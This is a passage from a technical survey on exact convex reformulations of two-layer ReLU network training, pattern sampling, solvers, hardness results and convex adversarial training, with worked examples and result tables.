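An earlier cascade passed whole images, rather than single classes, to the next verifier. In an MNIST example from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026), the semidefinite verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22% of images. Running a linear program first reduced the time to 72 minutes and raised the share certified to 36%. The linear program certified 14%, so the semidefinite verifier had apparently certified none of those images when it ran alone. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues attribute such losses to a solver that often fails to converge.

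## 2020 to 2026: exact convex training of two-layer ReLU networks

Duality also applies to training, which has remained nonconvex so far. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) proved that training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs on unperturbed data is equivalent to a finite convex program if the network is wide enough. The proof uses the same dualization step as the derivation for robust linear constraints, with a neuron in place of the uncertain data.

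### From weight decay to a sum of norms

Let the rows of the $n \times d$ matrix $X$ be the training inputs and the vector $y$ the targets. A network with $m$ hidden units has the outputs $f = \sum_j (Xu_j)_+\alpha_j$, where $u_j$ holds the input weights of unit $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its output weight. (A feature that always equals 1 can supply the biases.) Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|f - y\|_2^2 + \tfrac b2 \sum_{j=1}^m \big(\|u_j\|_2^2 + \alpha_j^2\big) .$$

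The second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and $b > 0$ sets its strength.

Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number and dividing $\alpha_j$ by the same number does not change the output, but it can change the penalty. A unit with $\|u_j\|_2 = 4$ and $\alpha_j = 1$ has penalty $8.5b$. Rescaling it so that $\|u_j\|_2 = \alpha_j = 2$ lowers the penalty to $4b$. In general $\tfrac12(\|u\|_2^2 + \alpha^2) \ge \|u\|_2|\alpha|$, with equality when $\|u\|_2 = |\alpha|$, so at the optimum the penalty is $b\sum_j \|u_j\|_2|\alpha_j|$. Rescaling does not change this expression, so we can set every $\|u_j\|_2$ to 1, which leaves the penalty $b\sum_j|\alpha_j|$.

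### A constraint on every possible neuron

Give each data point a multiplier $\lambda_i$ of either sign. Since $\|y - f - \lambda\|_2^2 \ge 0$, the squared loss satisfies

$$\tfrac12\|f-y\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \lambda^\top y - \lambda^\top f - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2 .$$

Suppose also that $|\lambda^\top(Xu)_+| \le b$ for every $u$ of length at most 1. Then $\lambda^\top f$ is at most $b\sum_j|\alpha_j|$, which the penalty covers. The training objective of any network is therefore at least $\lambda^\top y - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2$, and the best such lower bound is the dual problem

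$$\max_\lambda \Big\{ \lambda^\top y - \tfrac12\|\lambda\|_2^2 \;:\; |\lambda^\top(Xu)_+| \le b \;\text{ for all } \|u\|_2 \le 1 \Big\} .$$

This is a robust optimization problem. The planner chooses $\lambda$, and the constraint must hold for every neuron $u$ in the unit ball, the uncertainty set. The inner problem is to maximize $\lambda^\top(Xu)_+$ over the ball, and then $-\lambda^\top(Xu)_+$. This maximization is not concave, because a ReLU with a positive multiplier is convex in $u$.

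Pilanci and Ergen split the ball by activation pattern, meaning which data points make the neuron active. The diagonal matrix $D_i$ represents pattern $i$, with a 1 for each active point and a 0 for each inactive one. Neurons with this pattern satisfy $(2D_i - I)Xu \ge 0$, so $(Xu)_+ = D_iXu$, which is linear in $u$. Only finitely many patterns $D_1, \dots, D_P$ are possible, so the inner problem becomes $P$ convex problems. Branch and bound also splits on the signs of ReLU inputs, but with the weights fixed and the input varying.

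For each pattern and any $\eta_i \ge 0$,

$$\lambda^\top D_iXu \;\le\; \lambda^\top D_iXu + \eta_i^\top(2D_i - I)Xu \;\le\; \big\|X^\top D_i\lambda + X^\top(2D_i-I)\eta_i\big\|_2 .$$

The best $\eta_i$ makes this bound exact, since $u = 0$ meets the linear constraints and lies strictly inside the ball. The dual problem can therefore include $\eta_i$ as a variable alongside $\lambda$, as with robust linear constraints. It has $2P$ second-order cone constraints, two for each pattern.

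### The finite program and its network

Taking the dual once more returns to weights:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{v,w}\;\; & \tfrac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i - w_i) - y\Big\|_2^2 + b\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2 + \|w_i\|_2\big) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & (2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge 0, \quad (2D_i-I)Xw_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i .
\end{aligned}$$

Strong duality holds because $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0$ satisfy the norm constraints strictly. The vectors $v_i$ and $w_i$ each describe a neuron with pattern $D_i$, whose output weight is positive for $v_i$ and negative for $w_i$. The norms are not squared, so the penalty tends to set whole vectors to zero, as in the group lasso.

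Each nonzero vector of an optimal solution gives one hidden unit:

$$(u,\alpha) = \Big(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}},\; \sqrt{\|v_i\|_2}\Big) \quad\text{or}\quad (u,\alpha) = \Big(\frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}},\; -\sqrt{\|w_i\|_2}\Big) .$$

The network needs $m^*$ hidden units, where $m^*$ is the number of nonzero vectors in an optimal solution of the convex program. Some optimal solution has at most $n+1$ nonzero vectors. If the network has $m \ge m^*$ hidden units, the convex program and the original problem have the same optimal value.

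Once the program is known, its exactness is easy to check without duality. The formula gives a network with the same outputs and the same penalty as the program's solution. Conversely, any network gives a feasible point of the program, because units with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight can be summed into a single vector. By the triangle inequality, this never raises the penalty. The second argument works for any width, so the program still gives a lower bound on the training objective for a network with fewer than $m^*$ units.

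The result extends to any convex loss function. It covers only the training objective, so a globally optimal network may still predict badly on new data.

### Two data points

Let the inputs be $1$ and $-1$, both with target 1, and let $0 < b < 1$. A positive weight activates only the first point and a negative weight only the second, so there are two nontrivial patterns. (A weight of zero gives a third, but it contributes nothing.) The constraints require $v_1, w_1 \ge 0$ and $v_2, w_2 \le 0$. Negative output weights would only increase the error, so $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, and the program reduces to

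$$\min_{v_1 \ge 0,\; v_2 \le 0}\; \tfrac12(v_1 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12(|v_2| - 1)^2 + b\,(v_1 + |v_2|) .$$

The solution is $v_1 = 1-b$ and $v_2 = -(1-b)$, with value $b^2 + 2b(1-b) = 2b - b^2$. The dual constraints are $|\lambda_1| \le b$ and $|\lambda_2| \le b$, and the feasible point $\lambda = (b,b)$ also gives $2b - b^2$, which confirms that this value is optimal.

The recovered network has hidden weights $\sqrt{1-b}$ and $-\sqrt{1-b}$, and both output weights are $\sqrt{1-b}$. It computes $(1-b)|x|$ and misses each target by $b$. In the original nonconvex objective, the squared loss is $b^2$ and weight decay adds $\tfrac b2 \cdot 4(1-b)$, so the total is again $2b - b^2$.

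For $b = 0.5$ the optimum is 0.75. A network with one hidden unit can be active on only one of the two points, and its best objective is 0.875, so the width condition matters. Training with two units can also get stuck at 0.875. If both hidden weights are positive, neither unit is active on the second point, and the gradient does not push either weight across zero.

Pilanci and Ergen observed the same behaviour on five data points with one input feature. Stochastic gradient descent often got stuck in a local minimum with 8 hidden units, and more of its ten runs reached the optimum as the width grew to 15 and 50. Solving the convex program took about a second.

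### The number of patterns

The program is convex, but it can be very large. If $X$ has rank $r$, the number of patterns satisfies

$$P \;\le\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k} \;\le\; 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r .$$

The sharper bound for 100 data points is at most 200 patterns at rank 2, 9,902 at rank 3, and about $4\cdot10^{12}$ at rank 10. An interior-point solver needs at most on the order of $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$ operations, which is polynomial in the number of data points for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank. The best earlier method for exact training, a brute-force search over the units' patterns, took on the order of $2^m n^{dm}$ operations, which is also exponential in the width.

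For some convolutional networks, the rank $r$ is at most the number of weights in a filter, however large the image is. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels, that limit is 9. But with $r = 9$, the bound on the running time still grows like the 27th power of the amount of data.

### Sampling patterns

Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random vectors $g$, recording the patterns they produce on the data, and solving the program with only those patterns. The solution still gives a real network, but its training objective may be above the true optimum. If the sample in the two-point example contained only the first pattern, the program's optimum would be 0.875, the same value at which gradient descent can get stuck.

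Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, studied how many patterns are enough. Let the program contain $P_s$ sampled patterns, with

$$P_s \;\ge\; \min\Big\{ \frac{n+1}{\psi\xi} - 1,\;\; \frac2\xi\,(n + 1 - \log\psi) \Big\} .$$

If enough activation patterns are sampled at random, then with probability at least $1 - \xi$ over the sample, one further random pattern lowers the optimal training loss with probability at most $\psi$. For $n = 1{,}000$ data points and $\psi = \xi = 0.1$, about 20,000 patterns are enough, whatever the rank of the data matrix. The number grows with $n$ because the dual variable $\lambda$ has one entry per data point. Omitting a pattern from the convex program removes constraints on $\lambda$ from the dual, and adding a pattern lowers the optimal loss only if the current $\lambda$ violates that pattern's constraints.

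The theorem does not bound the distance to the global optimum, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Applying it to many extra patterns does not show that the network is nearly optimal, although they argue that it does. The chance that at least one of $T$ extra patterns lowers the loss can be as high as $T\psi$, so with $\psi = 0.1$ the guarantee is useless once $T$ reaches 10. A pattern that random vectors rarely produce could also lower the loss substantially.

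In a test with 40 points in the plane, the optimal loss hardly changed once the program had 128 patterns. Bai and colleagues compare that number with an upper bound of 11,239, but the sharper bound for such data is only 80 patterns, or 1,562 with a constant feature for biases. The test therefore provides little evidence about problems where sampling covers only a tiny fraction of the patterns.

### Solvers

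Bai and colleagues solve the sampled program with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. Like the Lagrangian decomposition for verification, it makes copies of the variables and penalizes disagreement between them. One copy appears in the loss, another in the norms and a third in the sign constraints. For the squared loss, every step then has a simple formula:

1. Update the copy in the loss by solving a linear system. Its matrix never changes, so the solver factorizes it only once.
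2. Shorten each vector in the norm penalty, or set it to zero if it is short enough.
3. Replace negative values in the sign constraints by zero.
4. Adjust the multipliers according to the remaining disagreement.

Each iteration takes on the order of $nP_s + d^2P_s^2$ operations. An interior-point method solves a new linear system at each step, and its operation count grows with the cube of the number of variables.

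The table shows averages over five runs with the squared loss. The tasks were to distinguish the digit 2 from 8 in MNIST and pullovers from bags in Fashion-MNIST, with about 12,000 training images each. The programs had 24 patterns for MNIST and 18 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Task | Method | Test accuracy | Time | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | backpropagation | 98.86% | 74 s | 422.4 |
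| MNIST | interior-point solver | 70.99% | 14,879 s | 1.1 |
| MNIST | ADMM, 10 iterations | 98.90% | 802 s | 223.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | backpropagation | 98.40% | 74 s | 540.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ADMM, 30 iterations | 98.52% | 424 s | 119.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 196 pixels | backpropagation | 98.12% | 25 s | 677.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 196 pixels | ADMM, 30 iterations | 98.45% | 11 s | 420.1 |

The interior-point solver found the global optimum of the sampled MNIST program, but the resulting network misclassified 29% of the test images. Bai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. ADMM did well because it stopped early, at a loss almost 200 times the optimum. With the cross-entropy loss, the interior-point solution reached 98.21% test accuracy, slightly below backpropagation. These results support ADMM as a practical way to train small networks, but they give no evidence that a globally optimal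 network predicts better. The experiment used 24 patterns for 11,809 images, which is far outside the range of the sampling theorem.

Another solver, from *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), first solves the problem without the sign constraints. This unconstrained problem corresponds to a network whose activation patterns are fixed in advance. The solver then writes each resulting vector as a difference $v_i - w_i$ of two vectors that satisfy the constraints. In the two-point example, the first pattern requires nonnegative numbers, so a solution of $-2$ would become $0 - 2$. The decomposition preserves the network's outputs on the training data, but it can lengthen the vectors and so raise the penalty. In tests on more than 70 datasets, this approach was faster and more reliable than standard gradient methods.

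### Approximation and hardness

Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, bounded the gap that the theorem of Bai and colleagues leaves open, but only for random data. Suppose the entries of $X$ are independent standard normal numbers, the ratio $c = n/d$ is a constant of at least 1, and $d$ is large. If the network's width is at least the larger of $m^*$ and $320(\sqrt c + 1)^2\log(n/\delta)$, and the program has half that many random patterns, then with high probability

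$$\text{optimum} \;\le\; \text{sampled optimum} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\log 2n}\,\cdot\,\text{optimum}$$

for some constant $C$. The required width grows only logarithmically in $n$ apart from $m^*$, but the constants are large. For 1,000 points in 500 dimensions with $\delta = 0.01$, the second expression is already over 21,000. Far fewer units can be enough in practice. With 300 points in ten dimensions, about 30 units optimized the objective well, although the full program has about $30^{10}$ variables.

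Kim and Pilanci also explain why gradient descent often works well. Each point where it stops corresponds to a global optimum of the convex program restricted to certain patterns, as in the two-point example. If fewer than half of the random initial patterns change during training, the same approximation factor applies to gradient descent.

No efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on all datasets unless P = NP. Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, proved this by examining the dual constraint. If every target is 1, the multipliers can be taken as nonnegative. Since $\max(t,0)$ is the largest value of $zt$ for $0 \le z \le 1$, the inner problem becomes

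$$\max_{\|u\|_2\le1} \lambda^\top(Xu)_+ \;=\; \max_{z \in [0,1]^n} \big\|X^\top\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,z\big\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side maximizes a convex function over a box, which is again a MAXCUT-type problem. Even finding a network whose objective is within 0.6% of the optimum is therefore NP-hard.

Training is easier on some datasets. If inputs of the same class never have a negative inner product and inputs of different classes never have a positive one, two hidden units are enough for an optimal network, and solving a small convex program gives their weights exactly. If only the second condition holds, a semidefinite relaxation with random rounding comes within about 25% of the optimum in polynomial time.

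Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, show that training is NP-hard even with two input features, where Pilanci and Ergen's convex program has polynomial size. The results are consistent because they concern different problems. Froese and Hertrich train without weight decay and fix the number of hidden units below the number of data points, whereas the convex program includes weight decay and may need as many units as data points. Width makes training easier even without weight decay. According to *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), this problem is NP-hard for two ReLUs, but a randomized algorithm solves it in polynomial time when there are as many ReLUs as data points.

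Training even one ReLU is hard in high dimension. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) proves that, under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT, the running time must grow like $n$ to a power proportional to $d$, and brute-force search already achieves this growth rate.

### Deeper networks and other activations

The derivation extends to more layers, but the number of patterns grows. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives a convex program for convolutional networks with three layers. Once the patterns of both ReLU layers are fixed, the output is linear in the product of the weights, and the program treats this product as a new variable. The program has such variables for every combination of a first-layer and a second-layer pattern, and sign constraints for both layers. Kim and Pilanci also list versions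 for transformers and for networks with several outputs. In each case the architecture determines the penalty in the convex program.

Networks with polynomial activations can be trained exactly without enumerating activation patterns. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) describes an earlier result for units that compute a quadratic function $ax^2 + bx + c$ of their input. The exact convex program is semidefinite, with two matrices of size $d+1$, and the network needs at most $2(d+1)$ hidden units. The dual constraint is quadratic in the neuron's weights $u$, which must satisfy a single quadratic condition, $\|u\|_2 = 1$. The S-lemma makes duality exact for nonconvex problems of this kind.

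A convex program can still be intractable. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) gives an exact convex program for networks without activation functions, whose variables lie in a cone related to the completely positive matrices. These matrices are sums of products $xx^\top$ with nonnegative vectors $x$. Deciding whether a matrix belongs to that cone is NP-hard in general.

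### Work of 2025 and 2026

*A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that sparse weights reduce the number of patterns. A neuron with two nonzero weights depends on just two features, so for 1,000 data points each pair of features allows at most 2,000 patterns. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and therefore fewer than 10 million patterns, while the count for unrestricted neurons is vastly larger.

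*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) uses the convex program to study the set of optimal networks for one-dimensional inputs. In this setting, the program has two patterns and a unique solution, as in the two-point example, but many networks can represent that solution. With two hidden units, the example has two separate optimal networks, which differ only in the order of the units. With three units, the weight of one unit can move gradually to the spare one, and all the optimal networks form a single loop.

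Applications use the sampled program. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses it to learn from preferences, and justifies sampling with a result that the optimum stays the same under mild conditions. Those conditions must ensure that the sample contains all the patterns needed by at least one optimal network, which a user cannot easily check. Kuelbs and colleagues instead rely on experience, reporting that a few thousand patterns give test accuracy on images comparable to or better than that of nonconvex training.

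The penalty also limits how sensitive the trained network is to its input. When the input moves a distance of 1, the contribution of a hidden unit built from $v_i$ changes by at most $\|v_i\|_2$, so the sum of the norms bounds the change in the output. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) derives a certificate of this kind from any feasible solution. In the two-point example, the bound is $2(1-b)$, twice the network's actual slope of $1-b$, because the two units are never active together. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) penalizes sensitivity during training. Its convex program allows several units with the same pattern, whereas under ordinary weight decay such units can be merged without increasing the penalty.

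## 2021 to 2026: convex adversarial training and where it stops being exact

The convex program of the previous section trains a network on clean data. In 2021 Bai, Gautam, Gai and Sojoudi derived a robust version, which they believed to be the first convex program for adversarial training, in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021). Bai and colleagues later extended it to the cross-entropy loss. For labels $y_k = \pm1$ and the hinge loss, the problem they start from is

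$$\min_{u,\alpha}\; \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_k\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \max\Big\{0,\;1-y_k\sum_j\big(u_j^\top(x_k+\delta_k)\big)_+\alpha_j\Big\}+\frac b2\sum_j\big(\|u_j\|_2^2+\alpha_j^2\big) .$$

Here the inner maximum is the true worst case, not the result of an attack.

### Neurons that never switch

In the clean program, the constraint $(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge 0$ guarantees that the neuron $v_i$ outputs $D_iXv_i$ on the data. If a perturbation switches the neuron on or off at some data point, this formula no longer gives its output. The program could then compute a low loss for a perturbation that causes a high loss in the actual network. Bai and colleagues therefore require the constraint to hold for all perturbed data.

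For data point $k$, let $e = 1$ if the pattern marks the point as active and $e = -1$ otherwise. The requirement

$$e\,(x_k + \delta)^\top v_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

is a robust linear constraint with a box as its uncertainty set. The worst $\delta$ lowers the left side by $\varepsilon\|v_i\|_1$, so for all data points together the robust pattern constraint is

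$$(2D_i - I)Xv_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1 ,$$

and likewise for $w_i$. Every entry of the vector on the left must be at least the number on the right. Geometrically, the hyperplane where the neuron switches must not pass through the interior of any box around a training point.

Bai and colleagues include every pattern that some perturbed version of the data can produce, which may be as many as $2^n$, but the robust program needs only the patterns that occur on the clean data. If a nonzero $v$ satisfies the robust constraint for $D$, the signs of $Xv$ match $D$, so $D$ occurs on the clean data. A pattern that occurs only on perturbed data therefore allows only $v = 0$. The clean patterns alone are usually still too many to include, and Bai and colleagues again sample patterns at random.

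### The worst-case loss in closed form

Since no neuron switches, the network is linear on each box. Let $d_{ik}$ be the $k$-th diagonal entry of $D_i$. At data point $k$, the active neurons add up to a single weight vector $\theta_k$, and the formula for linear classifiers gives the worst hinge loss. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{v,w}\;\; & \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \max\big\{0,\; 1 - y_kx_k^\top\theta_k + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big\} + b\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big) \\
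\text{subject to}\;\; & \theta_k = \textstyle\sum_i d_{ik}(v_i - w_i), \\
& (2D_i-I)Xv_i \ge \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1, \quad (2D_i-I)Xw_i \ge \varepsilon\|w_i\|_1 .
\end{aligned}$$

The loss is convex because $\theta_k$ is linear in $v$ and $w$. It contains the norm of the neurons' sum rather than the sum of their norms, so the same perturbation applies to every neuron, unlike in the triangle relaxation.

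The same worst perturbation applies to the cross-entropy loss, which becomes

$$\log\big(1 + \exp(-2y_kx_k^\top\theta_k + 2\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1)\big) .$$

The factor 2 comes from the scaled output that Bai and colleagues use. The score has the wrong sign in their theorem's formula but the correct sign in the proof. For regression with the squared loss, the worst-case residual is $|x_k^\top\theta_k - y_k| + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$, and training is a second-order cone program. For perturbations measured in another norm, the dual norm replaces the $\ell_1$ norm in both the loss and the constraints.

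Bai and colleagues also write robust programs for small convolutional networks. If the network uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, extra constraints ensure that the same value stays largest under every perturbation.

### An upper bound and its gap

Each feasible point of the program gives a network with the same worst-case loss and the same penalty. This implies the theorem of Bai and colleagues that, if the network is wide enough to represent the program's solution, the program's optimal value is an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training. The two values can differ because the program excludes every network with a neuron that switches inside one of the boxes. In robust optimization, such a program is called a safe approximation.

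The gap can be large. Suppose a network with no bias is trained on the inputs $1$, with label $1$, and $-0.1$, with label $-1$, using $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $b = 0.01$. At the second input, the robust pattern constraint requires $0.1|v| \ge 0.2|v|$, which only $v = 0$ satisfies. The program therefore returns the zero network, with a hinge loss of 1 on each input and an objective of 1.

The network $f(x) = 1.25\max(x,0)$ has a much lower objective. The first input can fall to 0.8, where the output is 1 and the loss is 0. The second can rise to 0.1, where the output is 0.125 and the loss is 1.125. The average loss is 0.5625 and the penalty is $1.25b = 0.0125$, for a total of 0.575. No network without biases has a lower objective. Such a network always outputs 0 at zero, which lies in the second input's interval, so only the slope to the right of zero can reduce the loss.

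The table also includes a program that keeps the robust loss but uses the clean pattern constraint. This program finds the best network, but its objective value is too low because it treats the neuron as off throughout the second interval.

| Problem | Optimal value | True worst-case objective of its network |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss, clean pattern constraint | 0.5125 | 0.575 |
| Adversarial training | 0.575 | 0.575 |
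| Robust loss, robust pattern constraint | 1 | 1 |

The gap can appear abruptly as the perturbation grows. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robust constraint still allows nonzero neurons, and the convex program finds the true optimum, 0.511. For any larger $\varepsilon$, the program returns 1.

A bias removes the difficulty here, provided the attacker cannot change the constant feature. The two intervals are $[-0.3, 0.1]$ and $[0.8, 1.2]$, so a neuron can switch at 0.1. The network $\tfrac{20}{7}\max(x - 0.1, 0) - 1$ satisfies the constraints and has zero hinge loss on both intervals. But if the intervals around the training points overlapped to form one long interval, no neuron could switch inside it, and the network would have to be linear there. In higher dimensions, each neuron's hyperplane has to avoid the boxes around all the training points, so more data or a larger $\varepsilon$ makes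 the restriction more severe.

### Tests of the ReLU program

Bai and colleagues first trained on 34 random points in the plane with $\varepsilon = 0.08$ and 360 sampled patterns. With a weak enough penalty, the convex program's decision boundary separated all the boxes around the points. The boundary from adversarial training with PGD cut through one box. Around the one training point they plotted, the program's loss matched the network's actual loss inside the box and differed from it outside.

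The main test used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 numbers. The program had 36 patterns, so the network had at most 72 hidden units, and $\varepsilon$ was 10, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacks were PGD with 40 steps and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Over seven runs, the convex program had higher accuracy than gradient-based adversarial training, both on clean images and under attack.

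Convex training also reached a lower training objective than the gradient-based methods, even though its optimum is only an upper bound on the optimum of adversarial training. The gradient-based methods must therefore have failed to find the best network. Their true objectives were probably even higher, because an attack can only understate the worst-case loss.

The convex program also beat two methods that train on relaxed bounds. Wong and Kolter's linear method reached 74.05% on clean images and 58.65% under PGD, and the semidefinite gradient relaxation reached 73.35% and 40.45%. Bai and colleagues conclude that these relaxations can be extremely loose and unstable. An ordinarily trained network reached 45.60% under PGD, more than the network trained on the semidefinite bound, but Bai and colleagues had to keep the semidefinite method's robustness penalty small because training failed at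 larger values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the relaxations work when properly tuned. It also measures accuracy under attack rather than certified accuracy, on a small two-class problem.

### Polynomial activations: an exact program

Kuelbs and colleagues found a case in which the convex program has the same optimal value as adversarial training. The hidden units in their network compute a quadratic, $\sigma(t) = p_2t^2 + p_1t + p_0$, instead of a ReLU. Kuelbs and colleagues chose the coefficients 0.09, 0.5 and 0.47 to approximate a ReLU. The perturbations lie in a Euclidean ball, each hidden weight vector has length 1, and the penalty is $b\sum_j|\alpha_j|$.

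Collect the weights in one matrix:

$$Z = \sum_j \alpha_j \begin{pmatrix} u_ju_j^\top & u_j \\ u_j^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Q & q \\ q^\top & \tau \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = p_2x^\top Qx + p_1q^\top x + p_0\tau .$$

The output is quadratic in the input but linear in $Z$. For each training point, the adversary minimizes the signed score $y_kf(x_k+\delta)$ over $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. This problem may be nonconvex, but it has a single quadratic constraint. By the S-lemma, the minimum is at least $s_k$ if and only if some $\lambda_k \ge 0$ satisfies

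$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda_kI + y_kp_2Q & y_k\big(p_2Qx_k + \tfrac12p_1q\big) \\ y_k\big(p_2Qx_k + \tfrac12p_1q\big)^\top & y_kf(x_k) - \lambda_k\varepsilon^2 - s_k \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

Every entry is linear in $Z$, $\lambda_k$ and $s_k$, so a semidefinite program can choose all of them together.

For a small example, let $\sigma(t) = t^2 + t - 1$, and let a single hidden unit have input weight $-1$ and output weight $-1$. The network computes $f(x) = 1 + x - x^2$. At the input 0 with label 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the lowest signed score is $-1$, at $x = -1$. A weight $\lambda > 1$ proves the lower bound

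$$1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{4(\lambda-1)} .$$

This is $-1.25$ at $\lambda = 2$ and exactly $-1$ at the best weight, $\lambda = 1.5$, although the adversary minimizes a concave function.

Exactness also requires that every solution of the program correspond to a network. The program writes $Z$ as $Z_+ - Z_-$, where both matrices are positive semidefinite and the trace of each one's upper-left block equals its lower-right entry. Grouping a network's units by the sign of their output weights gives such matrices. Conversely, Bartan and Pilanci had already shown how to split each such matrix into units whose weight vectors have length 1, using no more units than the matrix's rank. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value if the network has at least as many hidden units as the ranks of $Z_+$ and $Z_-$ combined, the same condition as for training on clean data.

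The S-lemma lets the proof treat the adversary's problem exactly, and the decomposition then turns the solution into a network. The proof also applies the S-lemma to the dual constraint on the neurons, as in the clean program. Both uses depend on having only one quadratic condition. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set is a box, which imposes a separate condition on each feature, so the same argument would give only a safe bound.

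### Small datasets and the last layers of a deep network

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the semidefinite program for two small classification datasets and attacked the networks with FGSM. The table gives test accuracy. The attack sizes were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the breast cancer data, and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 for Ionosphere, a set of radar measurements.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Weakest attack | Middle attack | Strongest attack |
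|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | standard convex | 99.3% | 86.4% | 44.3% | 15.0% |
| Breast cancer | adversarial convex | 99.3% | 86.4% | 82.1% | 76.4% |
| Ionosphere | standard convex | 83.1% | 76.1% | 62.0% | 52.1% |
| Ionosphere | adversarial convex | 80.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 64.8% |

The training program guards against Euclidean perturbations, whereas the attacks change each feature by up to a fixed amount. For the breast cancer data, which have nine features, the training radius of 1.5 covers such attacks only up to size $1.5/\sqrt9 = 0.5$. The program therefore does not guarantee the large advantage observed at sizes 0.7 and 0.9, even at the training points. Increasing the radius helped at first, but above about 2.3 the balls around points of different classes overlapped so much that the network predicted the more common class for every input.

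For ReLU networks, Kuelbs and colleagues replace the robust pattern constraints in Bai and colleagues' program with a penalty on violations, so they can train with standard gradient methods on a GPU. They report that violations stay negligible if the weights start at zero. But with even a small violation, the computed loss may no longer be an upper bound.

They used both methods to retrain the last two layers of a ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The main baseline was the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table gives test accuracy for different attack sizes.

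| Training of the last two layers | Data for these layers | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, polynomial | 1% | 93.4% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 1% | 93.5% | 58.5% | 38.9% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | all | 92.0% | 81.3% | 67.6% | 52.2% | 40.1% |
| Sharpness-aware, whole network | all | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.0% | 27.6% | 16.9% |
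| Ordinary, whole network | all | 94.0% | 58.8% | 38.6% | 24.6% | 17.0% |

With only 1% of the images, the polynomial layers improved accuracy under attack considerably, while the ReLU layers did not. Kuelbs and colleagues attribute this to the polynomial network's limited flexibility, which prevents overfitting on small samples. With all the images, the ReLU layers did best.

These results do not show that the deep network is robust. The convex program covers perturbations of the features that enter the last two layers, but an attacker changes pixels, and a small change in the pixels can change those features a lot. The attack may also have been weak, since strong iterative attacks at $8/255$ usually reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to almost zero, and here the ordinarily trained network kept 17%. The retrained network's reported robustness is close to that of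 the adversarially trained teacher of Melis and colleagues, and its clean accuracy is 18 points higher. This would be remarkable if confirmed, so the retrained network needs to be tested under stronger attacks and compared with networks trained with PGD.

### Training points and test points

Convex adversarial training is convex in the variables that represent the weights, whereas training on a relaxed bound is convex only in the perturbed activations, with the weights fixed.

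| | Training on a relaxed bound | ReLU program of Bai and colleagues | Polynomial program of Kuelbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks allowed | all weights | no neuron switches near a training point | all weights |
| Worst-case loss at a training point | upper bound | exact | exact |
| Choice of weights | nonconvex | convex | convex |
| Optimal value compared with adversarial training | at least as high | at least as high | equal |
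| Guarantee at a test point | new certificate from the same bound | needs a separate verifier | exact distance to the decision boundary |

Bai and colleagues state that the ReLU program's guarantees apply only to the training data. At a test point, the linear formula still gives the exact worst case if no neuron switches on or off within the surrounding box. If one does, the closed-form loss no longer applies, and a verifier has to bound the margin, as for any other ReLU network. Methods that train on relaxed bounds, such as the gradient relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, already include this step.

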